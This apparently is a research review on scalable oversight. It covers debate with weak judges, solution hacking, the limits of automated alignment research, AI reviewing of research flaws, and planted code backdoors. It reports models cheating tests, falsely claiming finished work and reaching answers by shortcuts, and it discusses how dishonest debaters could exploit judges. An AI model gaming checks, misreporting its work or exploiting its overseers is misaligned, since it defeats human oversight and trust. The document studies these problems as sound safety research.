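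This removes most of the help that a two-option question provides. The judge sees no rival solution, the share of wrong solutions depends on how often the model makes mistakes, and both debaters may be wrong. In the open debates that Kenton and colleagues analysed in 2024, by contrast, the opponent always had to disagree. The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

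Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, because plain accuracy would reward a judge who approved nearly everything. For wrong solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + R)

where C is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, A the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and R the number of right solutions it rejects. The same formula applies to right solutions with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge who approved everything would get 0 for the wrong solutions.

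| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
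| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

Debate helped the top three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two, though the experiment would probably have missed a gain smaller than three to five points in those two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable, so the overall range of gains is 7 to 16 points.

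These results are better than those the nine-task study found on closed tasks, even though the judges here had a harder job in one respect because they weren't given a second answer. When two consultants each wrote and defended a solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Based on the published counts, the Gemini judge accepted about 49% of wrong solutions after consultancy and 22% after debate. The rate fell from about 70% to 47% for the Opus judge and from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen judge. These reductions are large, but a judge that accepts between a fifth and a half of wrong solutions is still a weak safeguard.

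In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 20 flaws, the larger Qwen judge would catch about 8 flaws with consultancy and 13 with debate if it kept the same error rates. It would wrongly flag about 45 sound outputs with either method. The error rates could easily change on other work.

### Why the critic has to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better at classifying solutions as right or wrong than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution. In the two cases where debate didn't help, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or better by less than a point (the smaller Qwen pair). People often argue for debate on the grounds that checking a solution is easier than producing one, but that was true of every debater in the experiment, so it doesn't explain why only some of them helped their judges.

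They add the condition that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One judge did this on a programming problem called "Construct a tree", which asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or a report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program reported failure only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, found no error and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried a tree with three nodes and a sum of 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

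On a problem called "Blocked Points", the gpt-oss judge approved a wrong program with 99% confidence without checking the critic's objection. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer is 1, and the critic had pointed out this case. The judge replied with a table stating that the program handled zero separately and printed 1, but the program had no such rule.

The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 88% of these cases, both after consultancy and after debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person confirmed the labels, but the gpt-oss judge's fall is probably too large for labelling errors to explain.

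These figures cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges do when the critic is mistaken. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen judge, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The paper concludes that the judge probably mostly accepts what the critic says without checking, although its prompt told it to check for itself.

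This is hard to reconcile with a judge that checked in 98% of the cases reviewed. Critics probably make mistakes on the harder problems, where the judge would do badly anyway, so the critic's influence may not explain the whole drop. But a judge can also check superficially and then accept the critic's conclusion. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing judges the same solution with a critic who agrees and with one who disagrees.

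Results with a different judge also suggest that most of debate's benefit comes from the critic's own ability. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, it scored about the same as the smaller judge had. With consultancy, it scored much higher than the smaller judge, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the advantage shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. In all three successful pairs, debate brought the weaker judge's score to within three points of the critic's.

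That is useful if the critic is honest, but then a developer could use the critic's verdict directly. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the developer can't assume the critic is honest, and a judge who follows the critic would be easy to mislead. These critics had no reason to deceive anyone. A researcher who had worked on the earlier adversarial debates said the procedure sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than like debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial and want to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial procedures.

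The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's gains, because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Debate still gained 13 to 14.3 points for the three successful pairs, so the choice of measure does not explain the gains.

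Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the whole debate, and their verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases for the successful pairs. One good objection was enough, so this experiment offers no evidence that debaters can narrow a large dispute over many steps, as the safety case described earlier requires.

### How far five pairs can carry the claim

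Elasky and colleagues describe the critic–judge condition as a hypothesis that fits their experiments. Many explanations would fit results from only five pairs. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may matter more than the gap between critic and judge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether careful checking would help when the critic is no better. The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same model family and may therefore miss the same errors.

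When the researchers added mathematics, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of model pair and subject. One of the five is less impressive than it looks, because the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate seems to have avoided the harm that one-sided argument did, without improving on no argument at all. In the three original successes, debate also beat showing the judge only the solution.

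Elasky and colleagues want to use debate for research ideas, experimental designs and long plans. They suggest that a critic could point out a hidden assumption or a confound before the judge decides, but acknowledge that their results don't test this. The successful critics pointed to something specific, such as an input that breaks a program or a cell that breaks a rule, so the judge could settle the objection with a small calculation. A critic who calls a research question unpromising gives the judge nothing similar to calculate. The experiments also measured verdicts on finished work, not the effects of training a model on those verdicts.

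### Right answers reached by wrong methods

The main experiments left out mathematics because pilot debates had shown a problem with grading only the final answer. In one debate, the proposer had to find the largest value of a ratio over a set of sequences. It asserted without proof that a straight-line sequence gave the largest value, the critic accepted this, and the final number was correct. Under final-answer grading, this is a success for everyone, even though the critic did not examine the most important step.

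A model that reaches a correct answer through nonsensical steps might have memorised the answer. To account for this, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal collected olympiad problems released within the previous few months. They report in the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer by guessing, searching or extrapolating from a few cases at the step the problem was meant to test. Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of up to three other models looked for shortcuts. Of the answers that would normally get full credit, the panel flagged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among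 all solutions, right or wrong, it flagged 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

The exact rates are uncertain. Specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts they found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues infer that their figures are lower bounds. But if those error rates were constant, the panel would undercount shortcuts only where the true rate was above about 30%, and overcount them below that. The error rates vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so the figures for individual models could be too high or too low.

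A second experiment supports the general finding without relying entirely on the panel. The researchers told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they had guessed, this share should have risen.

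Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the user wants. In one of the flagged solutions, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers and found six that had the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer is correct, which is enough for a user who only wants the primes.

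Research has no answer key, so users usually care about the method, which is the main reason to believe the conclusion. A flawed experiment can reach a true conclusion, but the next one run the same way may not. Benchmarks that mark only the final answer can't reward a judge for noticing a flawed method. If a critic correctly objects to a bad step and the judge rejects the solution, the benchmark counts the rejection as an error whenever the final answer is right. Training on verdicts that consider only the final answer would reward shortcuts that work on problems with short, checkable answers.

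### Theories in which the truth is already on the table

Formal models of oversight often assume that the right answer is one of a fixed set. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They propose that two consultants who disagree should work together to find out why, and that either may adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

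Their theory assumes a finite set of candidate answers that contains the truth. It then considers only cases where the two consultants start with different answers and at least one is right. Leaving out some small error terms, the judge's accuracy is

P(both end on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. A judge with no ability at all chooses at random, so q is never below one half. From this they prove that working together beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants have a realistic sense of how likely they are to be right.

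The theory's strong assumption is that one of the two consultants already has the right answer. In the formal protocol, a consultant can only keep its answer or adopt the other's, so if neither starts with the right answer, neither can reach it. Limiting answers to a finite set is not a problem in itself, since even the programs below a given length form a finite set. Suppose the judge would be right 70% of the time if one consultant always had the right answer, but at least one consultant is right on only 60% of real tasks. When the consultants disagree, the judge's accuracy then falls to at most 42%, and the accuracy of a judge who knows nothing falls from 50% to 30%.

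The theory also leaves out cases where both consultants start with the same wrong answer, which may happen often when they are copies of one model. It assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the consultants agree on, so the judge would nearly always accept a shared mistake. Letting the judge answer "neither" would solve this in principle, but the judge would then have to assess each answer on its own, which is harder than comparing two.

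## Finding subtle flaws in research

A research paper can report accurate numbers from working code and still reach a conclusion that its experiments don't support. To spot the problem, a reader may have to notice that a comparison was unfair, or that a test didn't measure what the paper claims it did. Experts may also disagree about how much a weakness matters. The debate safety case described earlier was about an AI research agent, so the debate's judges would have to settle questions like these.

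### The case against trusting human judgement

A leading plan for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI agents do much of the alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The four researchers are at the UK AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, and two who worked on the debate safety case.

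In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps study the next. This work ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps assess its successor.

Some of this work is crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether it succeeded, such as whether a proof is correct or the code for an experiment works. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria for success. Fuzziness is harmless when people still judge well, as they do when deciding whether a picture shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps little on these tasks, because the new reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

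One such task is judging how much a test result shows about a model's behaviour in real use. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers measure something else, such as how often the model lies in a test.

The evidence that people judge such things badly is mostly historical. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light supposedly travelled through, until an experiment in 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists corrected the mistake because they kept testing their ideas, but a developer who deploys a dangerous system because of an optimistic assessment may not get a second try. The history shows that whole fields can be wrong for decades, but not how often a reviewer will misjudge a single alignment paper, which is the error rate a safety case needs.

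### Why training for approval hides errors

When developers train an agent on human ratings, they reward research that looks right to the raters, so the training removes only the mistakes that raters notice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's first 1,000 papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates exactly the kinds of error that reviewers caught, the next 1,000 papers will contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but the share that reviewers catch has fallen from 50% to 18%. A developer who measured the reviewers before training would greatly overestimate how reliable they are now.

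Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be hard to spot for other reasons too. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more papers than anyone can read carefully, and later ones may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

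This is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misbehave on hard tasks. But the developers caught this misbehaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

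### Sound papers that add up to a wrong conclusion

An assessment can also fail when every paper in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the next agent is not scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would bring the probability of scheming down to

1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers would have found the same reassuring results whether or not the agent was scheming. The results are then 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101 times as likely under scheming as without it, and the probability of scheming is

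0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

This is about ninety times higher, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would barely lower it. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time could approve all ten without encountering the problem.

Debate usually handles a large claim by splitting it into parts that together imply it. Here the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine them. A debater could point out the shared theory, which would help. But the judge would still have to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong, and the answer depends almost entirely on that estimate. If the judge said 1% instead of 10%, the probability of scheming would come out at about 1%. Splitting up the question therefore helps only if people can estimate the theory's chance of being wrong better than they can answer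 the original question.

### The reply from ordinary science

On a more hopeful view, much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people evaluate fairly well. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the example of researchers who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in many other ways. Others can repeat such an experiment, propose a different explanation and test its predictions. Alignment researchers also have better access to their subject than most scientists, because they can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed.

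Carlsmith contrasts this with conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think about an argument and discuss it. He considers humanity's record there much weaker. He aims only to evaluate research as well as the best human experts can. Spotting flaws in a superintelligence's work would be much harder.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in physics, and Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. They disagree about how many of the judgements in that estimate experiments can check before a developer acts on it. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical work will produce better ways to check the rest. But researchers would have to develop those methods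 on questions with known answers, then show that they also work on the judgements experiments can't check.

A field's record over decades is also weak evidence of how reliable a single review is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Part of the disagreement was over which papers were interesting, which matters less for safety than whether the findings are true. Carlsmith adds that when people judge a colleague's work, they rely partly on knowing that the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may lack that assurance about an AI agent.

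### One flaw in two nearly identical designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models notice a bad experimental design. The experiments came from papers that three top machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special attention. A language model wrote up each experiment as a proposal of about 1,050 words, then made a copy with one methodological flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text. After automatic checks, the researchers dropped pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858 pairs.

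In the most common flaw, found in 20.5% of pairs, the flawed design changes a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody can tell which caused the result. In other pairs, the flawed design tunes one method more than the other, or uses a metric that doesn't match the claim.

The judge is a language model that sees each pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets credit only if it prefers the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered and 73.5% when refusals counted as errors. The older Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders.

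Models that were right in only one order had usually seen the original first. Another model read Opus 4.6's explanations for its correct answers in these cases and found that 92% identified the planted flaw, so most were not lucky guesses. Opus 4.6 still accepted the flawed design when the order changed. In one published example, a model called leaving failures out of the win rate a red flag, but with the order reversed, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study.

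The models also tended to treat a detailed procedure as a rigorous one, and common practice in the field as evidence that a method was valid. One model favoured a design that leaked information into its training captions because the proposal disclosed the leak. Such errors are especially worrying in debate training, since a dishonest debater could learn to exploit them by adding detail and appealing to convention. The experiment didn't test whether people share these tendencies.

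### Why the researchers call their figures optimistic

Ebadian and colleagues describe the accuracies they report as optimistic estimates of reliability in real scientific oversight. Their judge compares a flawed design with a sound one that differs only in that flaw, and nobody is trying to mislead the judge. Real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses, and sometimes the only way to find out which design is better is to run both.

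In another test, models scored each design on its own instead of comparing the two. They scored each design from 0 to 100 three times and got credit if the original had the higher average. On 1,000 of the pairs, Opus 5 was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it was shown each pair together once.

Even this is easier than approving or rejecting a proposal, because the researchers compared the two scores afterwards. Under the signal detection formulas in the previous section, 68.8% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.69. A judge with that sensitivity, assessing one design at a time, would be right about 64% of the time if half of the designs were flawed. Like the earlier figures from this model, the 64% is illustrative.

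However, two features of the benchmark make models look worse than they are. First, the difficulty filter removed easy pairs, and real flaws may often be more obvious than those that remained. Second, some pairs are invalid. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, mostly difficult ones, and accepted 166. After adjusting for the difficulty of the sample, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%). Opus 5's headline score implies a 22% error rate, but its error rate on valid pairs could range from about 9%, if it failed every invalid pair, to about 26%, if it passed them all. The reviewers accepted only 66% of the pairs that three other strong models had all failed, so invalid pairs are probably overrepresented among Opus 5's failures too, and its error rate on valid pairs is likely to be somewhat below 22%.

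Calling the results "optimistic" seems fair when the task is approving real proposals, but nobody knows how optimistic they are, because nobody knows how common or subtle real flaws are.

In most of the pairs that reviewers rejected, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. Some saw a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. A benchmark with an answer key has to exclude such ambiguous cases. The reviewers also knew that one design in each pair was flawed and saw the differences highlighted, so their verdicts don't provide a human score comparable to the 77.9%.

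### Errors somewhere in a whole paper

A reviewer with a whole paper has to find the flaw before judging how serious it is. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), models inserted errors into papers from a 2025 conference, each invalidating a central claim, to make 713 test cases. The model under test then listed the passages it judged most likely to contain the error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead used SPOT, a dataset of 83 published papers with 91 real errors that their original authors had acknowledged.

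More recent systems do better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested a system that divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools.

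| Test | System | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all 91 errors | o3 | 21.1% |
| SPOT, 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 55.2% |
| The same 29 errors | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% |
| FLAWS, 713 planted errors | GPT-5, three guesses | 19.2% |
| FLAWS, 713 planted errors | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Psychology papers, 100 planted errors | Worst single system | 30% |
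| Psychology papers, 100 planted errors | Best single system | 71% |
| Psychology papers, 100 planted errors | All systems pooled | 93% |

The first three rows exaggerate the progress. The newer test used only equation and proof errors, and its grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. o3 had already found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts. The newer test also had only 29 errors, so the 95% confidence interval around the Google tool's score runs from about 73% to 98%. The tool still did much better than a single attempt by the same underlying model, which suggests that an organised search finds errors that one reading misses.

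False alarms are a serious problem for anyone who has to act on these lists. Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported on SPOT matched a known one, so a reader would have to check about 15 others for each match. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, though Son and colleagues consider this highly unlikely. Litvak didn't measure false positives, and pooling every system's output would add to them.

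In the psychology papers, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This fits the earlier concern about evidence that nobody can quote.

Pooling helped because the systems made partly different mistakes, but AI reviewers may still be more alike than human reviewers are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people. Replacing several human reviewers with several AI ones could therefore lose some of the variety that catches unusual errors.

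SPOT covers few of the flaws that *Tampered ML* is about. It has 37 errors in equations or proofs and 27 duplicated figures, but only four in statistical reporting and two in experimental set-up. It also contains only errors that somebody noticed and the authors admitted, so it can't include mistakes that whole fields overlook, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues fear most. Planted errors avoid this problem, but only for mistakes that the person or model planting them can think of.

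### Agents whose work the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents research the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original submissions, and so knew the questions unusually well, then graded the results. Some of the people who wrote those submissions also co-wrote the study.

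The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The author who reviewed it called this "a huge leap". A second attempt at that question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

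These flaws were obvious to someone who had spent months on the question, and no judge could be better placed to find them. A developer who delegates new research to an agent usually won't have a judge with that experience, because nobody has done the work yet.

AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms while the agents were working. But they mixed the fatal ones with many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. *Tampered ML* found a similar weakness in judges that identified the decisive flaw but gave it too little weight. The AI reviewers were also milder than the experts, mostly recommending a weak rejection where the experts saw a clear one. Because both of the agents' papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

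The results come from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail at research. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already sceptical of imminent runaway self-improvement, but they do report findings in the agents' favour. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion, and in all five cases where a subordinate agent misreported results, the main agent caught the problem before the final draft.

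### What nobody seems to have tested

FLAWS, SPOT, Litvak's experiment and the main results of *Tampered ML* all measure how well AI systems review research when nobody argues for or against it. The two case studies measure how well agents do research, and the experts only grade the results. The reviewing tests show how hard flaws are to find, but none of this work tests whether a weaker judge's verdicts improve with help from a stronger system, through debate or any other form of scalable oversight. No published study appears to have tested debate on finding flaws in research.

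The closest evidence comes from a side experiment in *Tampered ML*, which gave the judge a separate methodological review of each design in 896 of the harder pairs, with the criticisms sorted by severity. Accuracy rose, especially for Claude Opus 4.7, even though the judge didn't know that either design had been altered. This is encouraging for the use of critics to point out flaws. But the judge was a frontier model, and the reviewer had no reason to deceive it. Some of the gain could also come from how the pairs were selected. At least one of three strong models had failed each pair, and a model may get some of those right on a second attempt even without a review.

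Studies of AI reviews of real papers have mostly recorded users' opinions. Google's tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions to two conferences before their deadlines. In surveys afterward, 11.6% of 124 authors at a theory conference and 35.4% of 733 at a machine-learning conference said it had found substantial gaps in their theory. Only 55.8% and 64.8%, respectively, said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. These authors could tell good objections from bad ones because they knew their own proofs better than almost anyone, whereas the judges in a safety argument would know less than the system they supervise.

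*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a conference that added an AI review to the human ones. Across 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These preferences don't show that anyone reached a more accurate verdict, particularly if readers mistake detail for rigour, as the models did.

Results from other areas give little reason to assume that assistance will help judges find subtle flaws in research. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which assistance for human judges produced no overall gain. Its authors knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. Debates run by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues did improve human judges' accuracy, but they were about factual statements whose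 truth was already known. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses an agent's complete social science project as its motivating example, but it studies the rules of debate mathematically and does not test them on judges.

Researchers already have most of what they need for a first experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, and research finished after a model's training data ends. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether oversight techniques help those people do better. Such a study could show whether help from a stronger system improves people's judgement of research, but only for mistakes that some expert can recognise.

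## Reviewing code and long agent runs

In the programming contests that Elasky and colleagues used, a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. A developer reviewing a change to a working product has to judge whether it fixes the reported problem without breaking anything else, resists attacks, and is readable enough for others to maintain. Tests check only some of these qualities, and there is no answer key for the others.

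### What the tests leave out

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a security bug. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with /safedir. It would pass a simple test that requests a file somewhere else, because it would refuse to open that file. But the path /safedir-private also starts with /safedir, so an attacker could use a similar folder name to get past the check.

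In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that decide whether a patch works. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

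Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR expresses each agent's score as a share of that baseline. After this adjustment, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed them. Maintainers rejected some patches over style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. The changes were also small, with human patches for the same kind of issue altering about 17 lines on average.

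The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The study shows how limited test results are as evidence that a patch is acceptable, but it does not test debate, sandwiching or any other oversight method.

The 68% matters for anyone planning such a test. If every acceptable patch had the same 68% chance of approval, two maintainers would agree on a patch only

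0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 56%

of the time. They would probably agree more often in practice, because some patches are clearly better than others. Even so, an experimenter who used one maintainer's decision as the answer key would mark many sensible verdicts wrong. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. Asking whether a patch fixes the issue would likely give a more reliable label than asking whether to merge it, though it would leave out part of what reviewers care about.

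Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check one solution, so the tests can be too strict for a different one. When METR's maintainers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues, though with a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 19%.

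### Critics trained to find bugs

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out faults in code. To get programs with known faults, they paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

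For comparison, other contractors wrote critiques without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. However, a person had already spotted each of these bugs, so the sample leaves out any that people tend to miss.

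The contractors lost mainly because they made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the bugs were hard. McAleese and colleagues think that better human reviewers surely exist, but these contractors came from the group whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called flawless, and most of that data was not code.

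The critics also invented bugs, which was a serious weakness. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more invented ones and more petty complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or add comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones.

This test of scalable oversight resembles half of a debate, because the critic attacks the program but nobody defends it and no judge decides whether to accept it. The raters had a description of the known bug, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. A supervisor without that description must work out which of the critic's objections are real. The experiment shows that a model can find bugs that people miss, but not that people who read its critiques reach better verdicts on the code. Elasky and colleagues did measure verdicts when they added a critic to contest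 problems, though their judges were models.

### Eleven planted faults

Another way to help a weak reviewer is to make the code easier to check. Winninger (2026) tried this in *Steerability via constraints*, with Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model, as the reviewer. The codebase was about 500 lines of Python written for the experiment, with 11 backdoors, which are deliberate faults that let a program misbehave while still passing its ordinary tests. Winninger specified the backdoors by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, write them.

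The codebase came in two versions that did the same thing. The constrained version used strict automatic checks on the kind of data each function could accept and return, and stated each module's rules in a comment next to the code. In some runs, a 200-line program also showed the reviewer the functions and rules it needed. The reviewer read one function at a time and answered narrow questions, such as whether the code did what its description claimed.

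| Codebase | Backdoors caught without the tool | Backdoors caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Constrained | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

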